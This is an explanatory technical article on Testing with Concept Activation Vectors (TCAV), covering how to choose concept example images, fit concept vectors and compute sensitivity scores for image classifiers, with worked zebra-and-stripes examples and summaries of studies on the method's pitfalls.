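# Testing which human concepts, such as stripes, drive an image classifier's predictions

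## What it means to ask whether a classifier uses stripes

An image classifier is a trained network that scores an image for each class in a fixed list, such as zebra, fire engine or dumbbell. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) is a method for checking whether a concept affects one of those scores. A concept is any property a person can name and illustrate with images, such as striped, red or female, whether or not anyone trained the network to label it. An analyst gathers a few dozen pictures that show the concept, finds a direction inside the network that separates them from other pictures, and measures whether a step in that direction raises the class's score. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method, and its running example is how sensitive a prediction of "zebra" is to the presence of stripes.

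It is hard to tell whether a classifier uses stripes because nothing inside the network is labelled "stripes". A typical network receives a photograph as 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, and computes millions more from them. Its final output is one score per class. Only these scores are labelled with English words, and "striped" is not one of the classes. Kim and colleagues describe two vector spaces, one spanned by pixels and the network's internal values, the other by human concepts. They define an interpretation as a function from the network's space to the human one, and do not expect any such function to be complete. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) illustrates the gap by printing the raw bytes of a photograph of a lion beside the photograph itself. The bytes contain all the information in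 the photograph, but nobody could quickly find the lion in them.

### Layers, activations, logits and gradients

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before, forms many weighted sums of them, and applies a simple rule to each sum, such as replacing a negative result with zero. The numbers that one layer produces for an image are the image's activations at that layer. The network ResNet-50, for example, produces 256 different measurements at each of 56 × 56 positions in the image after the first of its main building blocks, for a total of 802,816 activations. After the last block, it produces 2,048 measurements at each of 7 × 7 positions, for a total of 100,352. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over a large collection of labelled photographs until the right class tends to get the highest score.

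That raw score is the logit. A fixed formula then turns the logits of all the classes into probabilities that add up to one, but concept tests use the logit itself.

A gradient is a list of rates. Suppose a layer had only two activations. If a tiny increase in the first raised the zebra logit by three times that increase, and a tiny increase in the second lowered the logit by the size of that increase, the gradient of the zebra logit at that layer would be (3, −1). Because the network's arithmetic is fully known, a computer can calculate these rates exactly for hundreds of thousands of activations. It can then use them to calculate how fast the logit changes when all the activations move together in a chosen direction, which is the rate TCAV uses.

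Much of the evidence on concept testing comes from a few standard networks. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) presented GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network, as the state of the art in that year's ImageNet challenge, an annual object-recognition contest (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Inception V3 is a later design in the same line. ResNet-50, which has 50 layers, belongs to the family of networks that won the 2015 contest (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*). The usual versions of all three were trained on the contest's 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, including zebra. They are over a decade old and far behind today's best models, but anyone can download them and examine their internal workings.

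### What a heatmap leaves out

Before concept tests, researchers commonly explained an image classifier with a saliency map, which is a heatmap over the pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented an early and influential version, which takes the gradient of the class logit with respect to the pixels of a single image and brightens each pixel where a small change would change the logit a lot.

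A heatmap does not show which property of a highlighted region matters. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, describe a heatmap of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker, that is brightest on the head, around a black eye and a red stripe. A reader cannot tell from the map whether the colour or the shape of those marks was decisive. Similarly, if a zebra's flank is bright on a heatmap, the classifier could be responding to stripes, black-and-white contrast, short hair, or the outline of a horse.

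A heatmap also covers only one picture. In the conference talk *Interpretability beyond feature attribution*, Kim discusses a photograph of a person that a network labelled "cash machine". Kim asks whether the person, the glasses or the paper mattered, which mattered more, and whether the answer holds for all other cash machine predictions. None of these questions is about pixels. Someone could form an impression of the class by inspecting hundreds of heatmaps, but in an experiment by Kim and colleagues, people reading heatmaps picked the more important of two cues barely more often than chance.

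### Encoded, sensitive, causal

"The classifier uses stripes" can mean at least three different things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the network *encodes* stripes, meaning that the activations at some layer can be used to tell striped pictures from others. The standard check is a linear readout, a small separate classifier that compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. If the readout fails on striped pictures it wasn't trained on, or does no better than one trained on randomly assigned labels, that is evidence against encoding, but not proof, because the network might hold the information in a form that a weighted sum misses. A readout can also succeed when the network has learned nothing about the concept. Alain and Bengio attached readouts to an untrained network for handwritten digits, with random weights, and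 the readouts' error fell from 8% to 2% on the way through the layers.

A stronger claim is that the zebra score is *sensitive* to stripes, meaning that shifting a zebra photograph's activations slightly in the direction that marks striped pictures raises the zebra logit. The claim is weakened if the logit falls or stays flat for many zebra photographs, or if arbitrary directions move it just as consistently. Sensitivity is a property of the network's own computation, so measuring it reveals more than a readout can. But a gradient gives a rate of change along every direction, including meaningless ones, so an analyst needs evidence that a direction tracks stripes before calling it "stripes". Any weakness in that evidence also weakens the claim about sensitivity.

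The claim most people have in mind is that stripes *cause* the zebra prediction: if the stripes vanished from the picture and everything else stayed as it was, the zebra score would drop. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, make this exact. For a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), an image I and the classifier's output f(I), the causal concept effect is

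E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)],

where E is an average over images and "do" means that somebody sets the concept by intervention instead of picking out images that happen to have it. One would reject the claim on finding that zebras with their stripes painted out still score as zebras. Only this third claim justifies saying that the classifier uses stripes in the ordinary sense, that its prediction depends on them.

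A network can encode a concept in its early layers without carrying it through to its prediction. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) compared two skin-lesion classifiers. For one, they pasted a microscope artefact into 40% of the melanoma training images, so that it became a shortcut to the diagnosis. The other was trained without the artefact. On test images containing it, the early layers of both networks encoded the artefact. The network trained without it filtered it out over the last few layers, while in the other it persisted to the logits. An audit of only the early layers could have wrongly concluded that both networks used the artefact to make their predictions.

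Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what can be read from a network's activations and what affects its answer. They trained a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and keeps a list of activations for each, to count simple shapes. In the final layers, a linear readout could recover the count from a patch containing a shape with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that patch's activations with those from another image no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, the readout was much less accurate, but the replacement did change the answer. This was one network on artificial images, but the results complicate a claim from research on language models. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) calls extractability a necessary but not sufficient condition for use. The results support "not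 sufficient", but they fit with "necessary" only if a poor linear readout is not taken as proof that the information is absent.

The difference between sensitivity and causation matters most for TCAV, which scores a concept by the fraction of a class's images whose logit rises along the concept's direction. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, on data where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour. Recolouring a bar did not change its prediction, so the causal effect of colour was zero, yet the TCAV score for colour was 1.0, the maximum. Goyal and colleagues say this was probably due to the correlation between colour and class. It could happen if most of the pictures used to define "green" also show vertical bars. The direction found from them would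 then encode orientation as well as colour, and moving along it would raise the vertical logit because of the orientation.

That result is hard to reconcile with the claim on Kim's slides that TCAV gives the importance of a concept "if and only if your network learned about it". Kim also co-authored the coloured-bars paper, so the correction came partly from Kim. The opposite mismatch may also occur. Stripes might matter a good deal in a picture where the gradient is near zero, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and removing every stripe from a zebra is a large one.

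### Concept hypotheses

A concept hypothesis consists of a concept, a class, a network and a predicted direction of effect, as in "Stripes raise the zebra logit in GoogLeNet." "Neural networks pay attention to texture" is not a concept hypothesis, because no single test could refute it. A hypothesis has to name the network because another one, trained on other photographs, may behave differently. It has to name the class because stripes that raise the zebra logit might well lower the horse logit. Without a predicted direction, an analyst could read almost any result as confirmation. One question in Kim's talk is whether gender matters to a classifier of doctors. A corresponding hypothesis would be, for instance, that the concept "women" lowers the doctor logit in this particular network.

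To run the test, the analyst must also choose a layer and a set of example images. These choices are conditions of the test, not part of the hypothesis. If the hypothesis that stripes raise the zebra score holds with one reasonable set of striped images but fails with another, the failure counts against the hypothesis, and the analyst should report both results.

Testing a hypothesis is different from generating one. Someone who already suspects that a classifier relies on gender to recognize doctors can test that directly, and may find that it doesn't. People without a specific suspicion first have to search for candidates among the network's internal directions or its mistakes. Any hypothesis they find this way still needs to be tested, preferably on images that weren't used to find it.

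A TCAV score tests sensitivity directly but can only suggest causation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of networks, groups concept activation vectors with linear readouts as methods that in general give no causal evidence about a concept's role. It recommends readouts mainly for proposing candidates, which the analyst then checks by intervening on the network. This is slightly unfair to TCAV, since a gradient does describe what the network would do if its activations shifted. But the coloured bars show how much shifting activations by calculation can differ from reducing the stripes in a picture.

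### Where the method came from

TCAV combined several existing ideas. The linear readouts came from Alain and Bengio, who called them "probes" and compared them to thermometers placed throughout a network without disturbing it. Their probes mostly predicted the network's own classes, and in ResNet-50 the error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the pixels to 31% after the last block. They noted that one could just as well fit a probe to any other label, to test whether each layer holds information about a given factor.

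*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tested whether each internal unit of a network responded where a human concept appeared in an image. The images were labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, with objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Units in early layers mostly matched colours and textures, while units in late layers mostly matched objects and parts. When the researchers rotated a layer's activations at random, which mixes the units together without losing any information, the number of distinct concepts matched to single units fell by 80%. Single units are therefore not arbitrary directions, but Kim and colleagues still let a concept lie along any direction, involving any number of units.

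Work on word vectors set the precedent for treating directions as meaningful. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reports that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector closest to "queen". *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) placed occupations along a direction from "she" to "he", with homemaker and nurse at the "she" end and maestro and skipper at the "he" end. Kim's slides list this work among the forerunners of the concept vector. The idea that networks represent concepts as directions is still a working assumption, and *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) introduces it as a hypothesis, citing Kim and colleagues among other sources.

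Kim and colleagues added the gradient along a concept's direction, which connects the concept to the score of a class. They posted the paper in 2017 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2018. They had four aims. Accessibility meant that a user should need little or no expertise in machine learning. Customization meant that the user could test any concept, including ones that nobody considered during training. Plug-in readiness meant that the network should not have to be retrained or modified, and global quantification meant that a single number should cover a whole class instead of explaining one picture. These aims concern what an analyst can do conveniently with a finished network, and they do not include proof of causation. Customization also has a drawback. The network receives only the analyst's pictures, not the word "striped", so anything else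 those pictures have in common can end up in the direction.

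## Choosing the concept and collecting its example images

To test whether a classifier recognizes zebras by their stripes, an analyst collects positive example images that show stripes and negative examples that either lack them or are chosen at random. The concept vector points from the negatives towards the positives. These two sets alone define the concept, so choosing the images carelessly changes the hypothesis being tested, even if the concept is still labeled "stripes".

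The images in a positive set should have little in common except the concept. For "stripes", striped shirts, awnings and fish in many colours would work better than fifty close-ups of zebras. The zebra pictures also share short hair, black-and-white colouring and the animal itself, so a high score might reflect those features rather than stripes. For "curly", Kim and colleagues suggest a set of hairstyles and textures, so not every picture contains hair.

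### Where positive examples come from

Many studies take their positive examples from Broden, a collection of 63,305 images. The researchers who developed network dissection merged it from five older datasets so that each of its 1,197 labels corresponds to an English word (*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, 2017). The labels include 584 objects, 47 textures and 11 colours, according to the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022). Some labels have as few as ten images. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) put the average for a typical concept at 50.

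A ready-made label does not guarantee a clean example. The network normally receives the whole photograph, including whatever surrounds the labelled object. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found in *Explaining Explainability* that the vector for "sidewalk" in a ResNet-50 was most similar to those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Many of the hedge pictures show a hedge beside a path or road, which may explain the similarity. Some labels are also wrong. *Hide and Seek* (2026) lists Broden concepts with unreliable annotations and prints a random sample of images for each.

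An analyst can use a search engine to find images of concepts that no dataset covers. Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures per concept this way for their test of the dumbbell class. For gender and similar attributes, they point to existing collections of labelled face photographs. Nicolson and colleagues used more images, 70 per concept, in a study of melanoma, a skin cancer. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used 50 to 120, depending on the source. More images make the vector less dependent on any one picture but don't correct a flaw that all the pictures share.

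Astolfi and colleagues also generated example images by giving three text-to-image models a fixed prompt with the concept's name filled in. Each model produced 200 images per concept. This is much less work than collecting photographs, but they warn that generated images may contain visual artefacts and often vary less than real ones. One model, GPT-Image-1, often produced concept images in recurring styles, so a vector meant to represent stripes could also encode those styles.

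### Negative examples set the meaning

The simplest way to compute a concept vector shows how much depends on the negatives. *ConEx* (2026), a method for explaining classifiers, uses the formula

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

where μ⁺ is the average of the positive examples' activations and μ⁻ is the average of the negative examples' activations. Whatever the two sets have in common on average cancels out. Whatever they differ in remains, whether or not it is the concept. The more usual method, fitting a linear readout to separate the two sets, also has no way of knowing which difference the analyst had in mind.

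Random photographs are the most common negatives, mainly because they are easy to get. But if the positives are close-ups of striped cloth and the negatives are ordinary photographs of animals, vehicles and rooms, the sets differ both in stripes and in whether a repeating pattern fills the frame. A vector fitted to them would probably respond to dots and meshes too.

The vectors of related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often overlap, so Kim and colleagues proposed relative concept vectors, which use related concepts as negatives. To form the relative vector for "striped", they take striped images as positives and a combined set of dotted and meshed images as negatives. All three kinds of image show repeating patterns, so that property largely cancels out, leaving what distinguishes stripes from dots and meshes. They used relative vectors in many of their experiments, including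 the one on zebras.

A relative test only compares one concept with others. Suppose that moving a horse photograph's activations in the direction from the average random picture to the average striped one changes the horse logit at a rate of −1, and that the same move for dots changes it at a rate of −3. If the relative vector is the stripes vector minus the dots vector, the logit changes along it at a rate of −1 − (−3) = 2, so the test favours stripes even though both patterns lower the horse logit. An analyst who reports a relative score therefore has to say which concepts were used for comparison.

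Some datasets include a third kind of negative, images that an expert has labelled as lacking the concept. These "absent" negatives seem the most exact choice, especially in medicine, where every image may show the same kind of object and differ only in details.

### Regular and irregular features in a melanoma classifier

Nicolson and colleagues compared random and "absent" negatives on a melanoma classifier. They were following up a published study of skin cancer diagnosis whose images were not public, so they built a similar classifier by taking a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and training it further on public photographs of skin lesions. Given a random melanoma and a random other lesion, this classifier scores the melanoma higher about 91% of the time.

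Nicolson and colleagues took their example images from a second dataset, in which experts had labelled 12 clinical concepts, such as regular and irregular streaks. They labelled three more concepts themselves: dark corners, dark borders and rulers in the picture. These have nothing to do with the disease, but a network could use them as shortcuts. For each concept they fitted 30 vectors, each with a different random set of negative examples.

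For the clinical concepts, the readouts behind these vectors correctly classified only 50 to 65% of unseen images, compared with 50% for guessing. Switching to "absent" negatives raised accuracy to 60 to 75%, still well below the 80 to 90% for the possible shortcuts.

The improvement also changed what the vectors meant. Nicolson and colleagues compared the concepts' vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. With "absent" negatives, opposed concepts were often each other's closest match, although one would expect their vectors to point in quite different directions. For example, "regular vascular structures" had a similarity of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures" and a zero or negative similarity with every other concept. This pattern disappeared with random negatives.

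Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared negative set was the cause, and the subtraction formula supports this explanation. If both vectors subtract the average lesion without visible blood vessels, both partly represent the presence of visible vessels. A similarity of 0.11 is weak, but it is enough to cast doubt on a score meant to measure irregularity. A better test might use a relative vector, with irregular structures as positives and regular ones as negatives, so that the presence of vessels cancels out.

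The TCAV scores alone did not reveal a problem. For many of the clinical concepts, they agreed across layers whichever negatives the researchers used, and irregular features scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would hope. Nicolson and colleagues still concluded that neither set of clinical vectors could give meaningful scores. Without the checks on accuracy and similarity, the same results would have looked like good evidence that the network uses the same concepts as doctors.

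High accuracy would not have settled the matter either. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted readouts for 148 Broden objects in a ResNet-50, using 50 positive and 50 negative images for each. They then fitted a second readout for each object, using the first readout's false positives as the positive examples. For "horse", these were pictures without horses that the first readout had mistaken for horse pictures. The second readouts averaged 74% accuracy without a single correct positive example, compared with 81% for the first. The vectors from the two readouts had an average similarity of 0.62, so a good part of what the ordinary vectors encode is probably scenery that tends to accompany the object. The vector for "car", for example, responded to roads and vegetation.

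### One concept, two datasets

If scenery gets into the vector, the same concept should produce different vectors when the example images come from different sources. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, using a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. For each of 32 concepts, they fitted one vector to images from ADE20k and another to images from Pascal, both parts of Broden. The readouts separated images with the concept from images without it reasonably well in both datasets, but the average cosine similarity between a concept's two vectors was only about 0.08. Two random directions in a space with so many dimensions would also have a similarity near zero. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling", 0.01 for "bag" and slightly below zero for "rock".

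Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the make-up of the datasets. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images but 0.5% of the ADE20k images. Some of the difference could also be sampling noise, since two vectors fitted to different images from one dataset are never identical. Astolfi and colleagues measure this noise by comparing vectors from two non-overlapping halves of the same example set, which gives a baseline for comparing datasets. Two vectors can also differ a lot and still give similar TCAV scores, because the score depends only on whether each vector raises the logit.

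Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which predicts the classifier's output from a list of the concepts in each picture. Its explanations did change with the dataset. For the class "hockey arena", the top concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. They recommend using example images that resemble the network's training data. This limits the freedom to test any concept with any pictures, which was one of TCAV's attractions.

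### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining a "bathroom" prediction by the concept "bathtub" assumes that the network can recognize bathtubs. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked such assumptions by fitting linear readouts for Broden's concepts to the activations of a network trained on ImageNet. They scored the readouts with normalized average precision, which measures how well a readout ranks images with the concept above images without it, adjusted so that scores for rare and common labels are comparable. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. The gap was wider in a dataset of bird photographs, with 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species.

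"Bathroom" scored 43.3%. The five concepts that an explanation method ranked highest for it all scored lower: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). A network is unlikely to identify bathrooms by their screen doors if its activations barely indicate whether one is present.

The comparison somewhat favors the classes, because their figures come from a network trained specifically to recognize those scenes, while each concept was detected only by a linear readout on another network's activations. Repeating the test with activations from a scene network made no significant difference, but this still didn't involve training a full network on the concepts. A network might also predict "bathroom" with confidence by combining weak signs of a toilet, a shower and a bathtub. A low score therefore doesn't rule a concept out, but an analyst should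 be wary of explaining a class by a concept that the readout can hardly detect.

People also have to be able to recognize the concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 online participants to tick the concepts present in a picture. Participants found 72% of those concepts when choosing from a list of 8, but only 57% when choosing from a list of 32.

### Stripes on the left

A concept vector can also encode position, because it usually has a separate weight for each of a layer's measurements at each position in the image. If all the striped examples have their stripes on the left, the weights for the left side matter most and the vector represents "stripes on the left".

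Nicolson and colleagues studied this with Elements, an artificial dataset designed so that the right answers are known in advance. In the standard version, each image is 256 pixels square and contains four objects. Every object has one of five shapes, one of six colours and one of three textures (spots, diagonal stripes or solid), and its size, brightness and location vary. The classes are combinations such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles". A network can reach high accuracy on all of them only if it handles shape, colour and texture correctly, and theirs reached 99.98% on unseen images. They can also control where objects appear in the training or example images and which properties go together, for instance by allowing only triangles to be red.

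The position test added classes such as "striped triangles on the left". Vectors from examples with stripes on the left got high TCAV scores for that class, while vectors from examples with stripes on the right often scored no differently from random ones. An analyst who collected only examples with stripes on the right might have concluded that stripes didn't matter. Deliberately comparing left and right vectors, however, can show that a network treats the two sides of an image differently.

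To see whether a vector depends on position, one can compute its spatial norms. Write v(h, w, d) for the weight on measurement d at row h and column w. The spatial norm at that position is

n(h, w) = √( Σ_d v(h, w, d)² ).

A heatmap of the vector's norm at each position shows which parts of the image can affect the test, since positions with a norm near zero contribute almost nothing. A single vector's map is often uneven only because of the random negative images used to train it, so Nicolson and colleagues average the maps of many vectors. The average map was even for ordinary striped images. When they greyed out the middle or the edges of the example images, the average map became uneven in a matching pattern.

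In the melanoma study, the norms for the clinical concepts were highest in the centre, where the lesion is, as they should be. For "dark borders" they were high mainly along the top, although a dark border can be on any side. Nicolson and colleagues refitted the vectors after randomly flipping the example images horizontally and vertically. The readouts became more accurate, but the map of norms stayed rather one-sided, so the example images were only part of the problem.

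Another remedy is to sum each measurement over all positions before fitting, which forces the vector to have the same weights everywhere. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of ordinary readouts from 83% to 85%. It also made the vector for "building" less likely to rely on the upper corners of the picture, where it had probably been detecting sky. Summing would be a poor choice for a concept like "dark corners", which is defined by its position.

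### Altered example images

Someone who wants a particular result could also tamper with the example images. Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, showed that slight changes to these images can alter which concepts appear to matter, even when the classifier stays the same. In their experiments, a relevant concept, such as scales for snakes, could lose much of its apparent importance, and an irrelevant one, such as corgis for honeycombs, could gain some. The strength of the effect varied with the concept, class and layer, but the tampering did not always require access to the network being tested.

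Brown and Kvinge call the small example set a single point of failure. An auditor testing a company's classifier should not rely on example images that the company supplies. It is safer to collect the images independently, record where they came from, and repeat the test with a second set from an unrelated source.

### Signs of a bad example set

- The readout does little better than guessing on images it wasn't fitted to. Either the pictures don't show the concept consistently or the layer doesn't encode it in a form that a linear readout can find.
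- Sorting other images by their similarity to the vector brings up the wrong thing. When Kim and colleagues sorted striped pictures by a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, which suggests that the vector had picked up business clothing.
- Accuracy collapses when the background changes. In the tests by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, it fell from 83% to 55% when they placed the objects in front of random backgrounds, although the odd look of such pictures may explain part of the drop.
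- Vectors for opposed concepts are more similar to each other than to anything else.
- The averaged spatial norms favour one side of the image, and nothing about the concept explains why.
- A second set from another source gives a very different vector, well beyond the difference between two halves of the first set.
- Nobody can say who collected the images, or whether anyone has edited them since.

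## Fitting the concept vector and computing the sensitivity score

The analyst picks a layer, runs the positive and negative example images through the network, and records the layer's activations for each image. Fitting a linear readout to the two groups of activations gives the concept vector. The analyst then runs photographs of the class through the same network and computes how fast the class logit changes along the vector for each one. The sensitivity score is the fraction of photographs for which this rate is positive.

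### From activations to a vector

Write a(x) for the activations of image x at the chosen layer. Kim and colleagues lay out a layer's grid of positions and measurements as one long list, so after the last block of ResNet-50, for example, a(x) would have 100,352 entries. The readout computes

w · a(x) + b,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. If the total is above zero, the readout labels the image "striped". Fitting it means choosing the weights w and the offset b so that most positive examples come out above zero and most negative ones below.

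The boundary consists of the activations for which the total, w · a + b, is zero. It is a line if there are two activations and a plane if there are three. The weights w form a vector perpendicular to the boundary, called its normal. This is because w · a₁ + b and w · a₂ + b are both zero for any two points a₁ and a₂ on the boundary. Subtracting one from the other gives w · (a₁ − a₂) = 0, so w is perpendicular to the line joining them. Dividing w by its length gives the concept vector v, which has length one and points towards the side where the total is positive.

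### The rate of change along the vector

Let h(a) be the zebra logit that the remaining layers compute from activations a. Kim and colleagues define the conceptual sensitivity of image x as

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(a(x) + εv) − h(a(x))] / ε.

The sensitivity score is the change in the logit after a step of length ε along v, divided by ε, in the limit as ε approaches zero.

Nobody has to take these steps in practice. Write g for the gradient of the zebra logit at a(x), with entries g₁, g₂ and so on. The step moves activation number i by εvᵢ, which changes the logit by about gᵢ × εvᵢ. Adding up these changes gives

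h(a(x) + εv) = h(a(x)) + ε(g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + …) + r(ε),

where r(ε) is an error that shrinks faster than ε. Subtract h(a(x)), divide by ε, and let ε go to zero. The error term disappears, leaving

S(x) = g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + … = g · v.

The gradient doesn't depend on the concept, so an analyst can compute it once per photograph and reuse it for stripes, dots or any other concept. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out that the formula requires the logit to be smooth at a(x). A network that replaces negative numbers with zero has kinks, but an image will almost never land exactly on one.

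The TCAV score is then the number of class images with S(x) > 0, divided by the number of class images.

### Five zebra photographs

Suppose a layer has only three activations and the vector for "striped" is v = (0.8, 0.6, 0). For the first zebra in the table below, the sensitivity is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0 × 2 = 1.1.

| Zebra image | Gradient of the zebra logit | S(x) with v = (0.8, 0.6, 0) | S(x) with v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
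|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5, 2) | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | (−0.3, 0.2, 3) | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| 4 | (2, −1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 5 | (0.2, 0.1, −1) | 0.22 | 0.2 |
| TCAV score | | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.8. The largest gradient entry in the table, a 3 for the third image, does not affect the result because the stripes vector has a zero for that activation.

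Turning the vector to (0.6, 0.8, 0) flips the sign of the second image's sensitivity and lowers the score to 0.6. The two vectors are only 16 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.96. Real vectors for the same concept often differ by much more. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) fitted the usual kind of readout in a ResNet-50 several times, changing only the random negatives. The vectors had an average similarity of 0.40. Sensitivities near zero are the most likely to change sign.

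### What the fraction leaves out

The second zebra counts as much as the first toward the score of 0.8, although its sensitivity is eleven times smaller. If every gradient in the table were a thousand times smaller, the score would still be 0.8. A score of 1.0 therefore means the effect is positive on every image, but the effect may still be small. Kim and colleagues chose to count only the sign because it makes the result easy to interpret, and they mention that a measure could also take size into account.

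As Wenkmann and Garreau say, a score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect, but the concept might still raise the logit strongly for half the zebras and lower it strongly for the other half. A score of 0 can also mean two things. Schnoor and colleagues note that a sensitivity of exactly zero counts the same as a negative one, so the score is 0 both when the concept has no effect on the logit and when it always lowers the logit. They propose a smooth replacement for the sign count. At a layer that feeds directly into the logits, every image of a class has the same gradient, so a single concept vector can score only 0 or 1.

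Reporting the average sensitivity alongside the score would help, but comparing averages between concepts is risky. In *Concept Gradient*, Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022) give an example in which the output is 0.1 times one concept plus 1 times another, so the second matters ten times as much. A hidden layer stores the first concept at a hundredth of its natural scale. A one-unit change in that layer then represents a hundred units of the first concept, so the sensitivities are 10 and 1, which reverses the order of importance, although the signs are still correct. Bai and colleagues say such extreme scaling is probably rare in well-trained networks, and they saw little practical difference between ways of correcting for it.

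The derivative also measures only the effect of a small change to pictures that already have stripes. Suppose the zebra logit depended on the amount of stripes s as 6s − s², which peaks at s = 3, and every zebra photograph had s = 3.2. The slope there is 6 − 6.4 = −0.4, so the TCAV score would be 0, yet removing the stripes altogether would cut the logit by about 9. A reader could wrongly conclude from the score that stripes matter little to this made-up network, when it is 0 because the photographs have slightly more than the amount that maximizes the logit.

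A relative vector limits the score's meaning further, because even a score of 1.0 for "striped" ranks stripes only against the patterns used as negatives, not against colour or body shape.

### Ways to fit the vector

According to Wenkmann and Garreau, the original TCAV code uses a support vector machine by default. This method finds the boundary with the widest margin between the two groups, with a penalty for examples that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side. The code also offers logistic regression, which turns w · a(x) + b into a probability that the image shows the concept and selects the weights that make the true labels most likely.

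The difference of means, μ⁺ − μ⁻, is simpler because it requires no search for a boundary. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call it a Pattern-CAV. The FastCAV of Schmalwasser and colleagues subtracts the average m of all the examples instead. If a fraction p of the examples are positive, then m = pμ⁺ + (1 − p)μ⁻, so

μ⁺ − m = (1 − p)(μ⁺ − μ⁻).

The two vectors have the same direction and differ only in length, which stops mattering once both are scaled to length one.

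Schmalwasser and colleagues compared these methods on textures from Broden, with 60 positive and 60 random images per vector. They included two other readouts. Ridge regression fits the labels by least squares while penalizing large weights, and linear discriminant analysis adjusts the difference of means for how the activations vary within each group. The results for ResNet-50, averaged over layers and concepts, were:

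| Method | Accuracy on unseen images | Similarity between vectors fitted with different random images |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (FastCAV) | 89% | 0.79 |
| Support vector machine | 87% | 0.40 |
| Logistic regression | 92% | 0.65 |
| Ridge regression | 93% | 0.60 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 72% | 0.08 |

The difference of means was also 46 times as fast to compute as the support vector machine, on average over the eight networks tested. A stable vector can still be wrong, and the stability of the difference of means is a little less impressive than it looks, because every run used the same positive images and therefore the same μ⁺.

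In GoogLeNet, the support vector machine and the difference of means led to the same broad conclusions. With both, "red" was the most important of the tested colours for fire engines, and "striped" influenced the zebra class. Both also gave "striped" some importance for ladybugs in the later layers, which Schmalwasser and colleagues tentatively attributed to blades of grass in the photographs.

The two methods sometimes differ widely in accuracy. At one layer of a vision transformer, a support vector machine classified 95% of unseen images correctly, while the difference of means classified only 55% correctly. The gap exceeded 25 percentage points for 2.8% of all vectors, and the difference of means was more accurate in most of those cases.

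### Why a good boundary can give a bad direction

A readout is fitted for high accuracy, but TCAV needs the direction in which activations move when the concept appears. Pahde and colleagues show that the readout's direction can be quite different from this one.

In a hypothetical layer with two activations, stripes raise the first by 1 and don't change the second, so the concept's direction is (1, 0). Something unrelated, such as the photograph's brightness, raises or lowers both activations together. The best way to detect stripes is to subtract part of the second activation from the first, because this cancels much of the effect of brightness. If the variance of the shared movement is ten times that of the independent noise in each activation, a formula that Pahde and colleagues derive gives the best weights as proportional to (1, −0.83), which is 40 degrees away from the concept's direction.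 The difference of means stays at (1, 0), apart from sampling error, because average brightness is the same in both groups.

Now suppose the zebra logit doesn't depend on the first activation and falls as the second rises, with gradient (0, −1) for every zebra. Adding stripes would not change the logit, and the sensitivity along (1, 0) is zero. But the sensitivity along the readout's unit normal is 0.64, so every zebra would count as positive and the TCAV score for stripes would be 1.0.

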